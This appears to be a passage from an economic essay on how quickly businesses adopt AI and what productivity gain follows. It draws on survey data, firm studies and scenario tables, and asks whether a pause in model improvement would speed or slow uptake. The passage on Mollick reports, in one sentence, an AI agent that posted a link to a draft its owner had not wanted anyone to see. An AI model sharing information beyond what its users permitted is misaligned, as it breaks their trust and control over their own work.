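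That change, which followed an executive order, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). It seems to have made little difference, but an earlier change mattered a lot. Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. That measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the survey began asking about AI use in any business function (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Joining the two series would therefore overstate the growth in AI use.

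Large firms are more likely to use AI. In autumn 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five, according to Willison's averages. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 18% of firms that used AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

Other measures are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Its chart appears to use data from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers probably aren't typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI.

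The same executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. They expect it to add 1.4% over the next three, presumably with better models than today's.

On the logit scale, the Census share rose by about 0.5 in a year. If it continued at that rate, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by about the middle of 2033. The electric share of factory power rose less than a third as fast between 1904 and 1929, by about 0.14 a year, but the two measures aren't equivalent. A firm counts as a user even if one person asked a chatbot one question, while a single electric motor in a factory added almost nothing to the electric share. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a fairer comparison.

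### Firms that have the tools but not the gain

In *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (October 2026), the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, estimated that UK productivity could grow 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year faster if firms closed their "AI ambition gap". This gap is the benefits that AI could bring firms but so far hasn't.

The institute reviewed existing studies and interviewed experts from business, academia and government, so its figure depends on other people's estimates rather than a new measurement of what British firms gained. Bytes Technology Group, a technology company, commissioned the work and would probably benefit if firms invested more. The institute doesn't assume that models stop improving, but its estimate fits that scenario better than most forecasts do because it attributes the gap to management, skills and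 unchanged workflows. In its evidence, 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, but only a quarter have changed how they work to make the most of it.

Little of the gain shows in British statistics so far. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* reports that the largest contributions to UK productivity growth over the past year came from sectors that use little AI, such as retail and cleaning. Sectors highly exposed to AI contributed about 0.2 percentage points, and AI may not have caused all of that.

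Ethan Mollick describes a similar gap inside companies in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), based on what executives tell him. He writes that in almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, but the company as a whole has not. The teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people, and in doing so they intrude on the work of legal, marketing and sales departments and start political fights.

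This is testimony, and Mollick gives no measurements of the teams' output. The top of his range also looks doubtful. In a company of 10,000 people, three teams of three working at ten times their old rate would add only 0.8% to total output, but at a hundred times they would add almost 9%, which would be hard to miss. The highest figures probably describe particular projects, or work that is worth less to the company than its volume suggests. The teams also have better models than they had a year ago, so some of the gain comes from the models rather than from how the teams work.

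Mollick's explanation is more useful than his numbers. He argues that AI products serve one person at a time, so a company that buys 10,000 accounts gets no advantage from being an organisation. He describes a study in which Google researchers put an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked how a poster was going, it posted a link to a draft that the owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. A scaffold could stop an agent from sharing drafts without permission. It would be harder to build a scaffold that gave the agent a sense of who should be told what, and a frozen model might never acquire that sense.

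### Whether a halt would speed adoption up or slow it down

AI models have not stopped improving for long enough to test this, so both sides of the argument rest on inference from other cases.

Firms might adopt AI faster if models stopped improving, because they could settle on a way of working. David argued that during the personal computer boom, relentless innovation was "inimical to the stabilization of routine". Users had to keep adjusting to new software and learning it, which left little time to become efficient with what they had. If the same is true of AI, a halt would let a firm write procedures, train staff and build tools that would still be useful in five years.

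Trust also takes time to build. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, recalls helping an airline introduce a planning system when she worked at Google. The system had proved its value, but the airline's controllers took 18 months to go from accepting half of its recommendations to accepting almost all. This is one former executive's recollection. If the airline had replaced the system every few months, the controllers would presumably have had to judge each new one afresh.

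The case for slower adoption starts from the definition of a general purpose technology, which includes continued improvement. Electrification didn't gain momentum until after 1914–17, when the price of power fell substantially, partly because power stations became more efficient. Firms then rebuilt their factories in the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment. If AI models stopped improving, firms could lose the equivalent benefits of falling prices and easy investment. The list prices of existing models have been falling by only about 7% a year, and investors who had put in money expecting better models might withdraw it.

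*Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) cites the Apollo economist Torsten Slok, who writes that companies outside the technology sector are pulling back because they see no financial return. Those companies can still hope that the next model will be reliable enough to justify the expense. If models stopped improving, some would probably cancel projects they now keep going.

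The effect would therefore depend on the firm. A firm that already gets good results would have more reason to reorganise, because the investment would last longer, while one that finds today's models too unreliable would have less reason to stay interested. With no new models to sell, AI developers could compete by helping customers use the existing ones, and their engineers would have more time to do so. It is unclear whether this would make up for a fall in investment.

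The Census survey could show fairly quickly which effect was stronger, because firms also report whether they expect to use AI within six months. These forecasts used to be unreliable. In late 2023, according to US Bureau of Economic Analysis research reported by TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 the forecasts were much more accurate. Just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% did. A sharp change in firms' plans after a halt would be an early sign of its effect, though it wouldn't show how deeply they used the tools.

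### Limits that better tools do not remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is limited by how quickly people, organisations and institutions can change, and expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Adoption is likely to be slowest where errors can do serious harm, because such work needs stronger evidence of safety and often a regulator's approval.

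The AI Futures Project disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It pointed out that people in fields such as medicine already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and argued that much more capable AI could overcome obstacles that slow ordinary technologies. If AI stopped improving, the argument about more capable AI would no longer apply, which would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The argument about individual use would still hold, but the gains from such use are limited. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a rash may save ten minutes, while the hospital's procedures for referring and treating patients stay the same.

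Liability is already holding back some projects. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who thinks they might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Banks worry about having to pay if an agent buys something a customer didn't want. A better scaffold could ask the customer to confirm each purchase, but someone still has to bear the loss when the confirmation fails. A frozen model might make such risks easier to insure, because its record would keep growing without model changes making the older data less informative. A regulator could likewise approve one fixed system without wondering whether the next version would behave differently.

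Work that people must do in person reduces the total that AI software could ever add, whereas liability and regulation may only delay a gain. A language model can write a care plan, but a nurse still has to wash the patient, and a roofer gains little from faster invoicing.

### The same gain over 5, 10 and 20 years

To see how much the pace matters, suppose existing models would eventually raise the economy's output by 10%, with the gain arriving in equal yearly steps until it is complete. The extra output is measured as a multiple of one year's output at the starting level.

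| Time to reach the full gain | Extra growth a year | Gain after 5 years | Extra output over 10 years | Extra output over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 points | 10% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 10 years | 1 point | 5% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 years | 0.5 points | 2.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

All three economies end up 10% richer, but over the first ten years the fast one gets three times as much extra output as the slow one. On paths like these, the Productivity Institute's figure of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year could mean a 10% gain over 14 to 20 years, or a 5% to 7% gain over ten years.

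At first, the cost of reorganising exceeds the gain. If it totals 15% of one year's output, as at the web shop, and firms spread it evenly over the same period as the gain, the economy starts 3% down on the five-year path and 0.75% down on the twenty-year path. Under these assumptions, the yearly gain overtakes the yearly cost after a year and a half on every path, so faster adoption makes the initial loss larger without prolonging it.

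Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. If firms went from 5% to 95% of the gain in ten years along such a curve, they would add about 0.4 points to growth in the first year and 1.5 points a year in the middle. Over the first three years they would add 1.9%, compared with 0.6% on a similar twenty-year curve. Executives expect 1.4% over the next three years, which is between the two. This is only a forecast, and they are probably assuming better models, but it gives little support to the five-year path.

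Permanent limits can reduce output more than delay does. If liability, regulation and physical work ruled out a quarter of the 10% gain, leaving 7.5%, adoption over five years would produce only 1.3 years' worth of extra output over twenty years. The full 10% would produce 1.5 years' worth over the same period, even if it took ten years to arrive.
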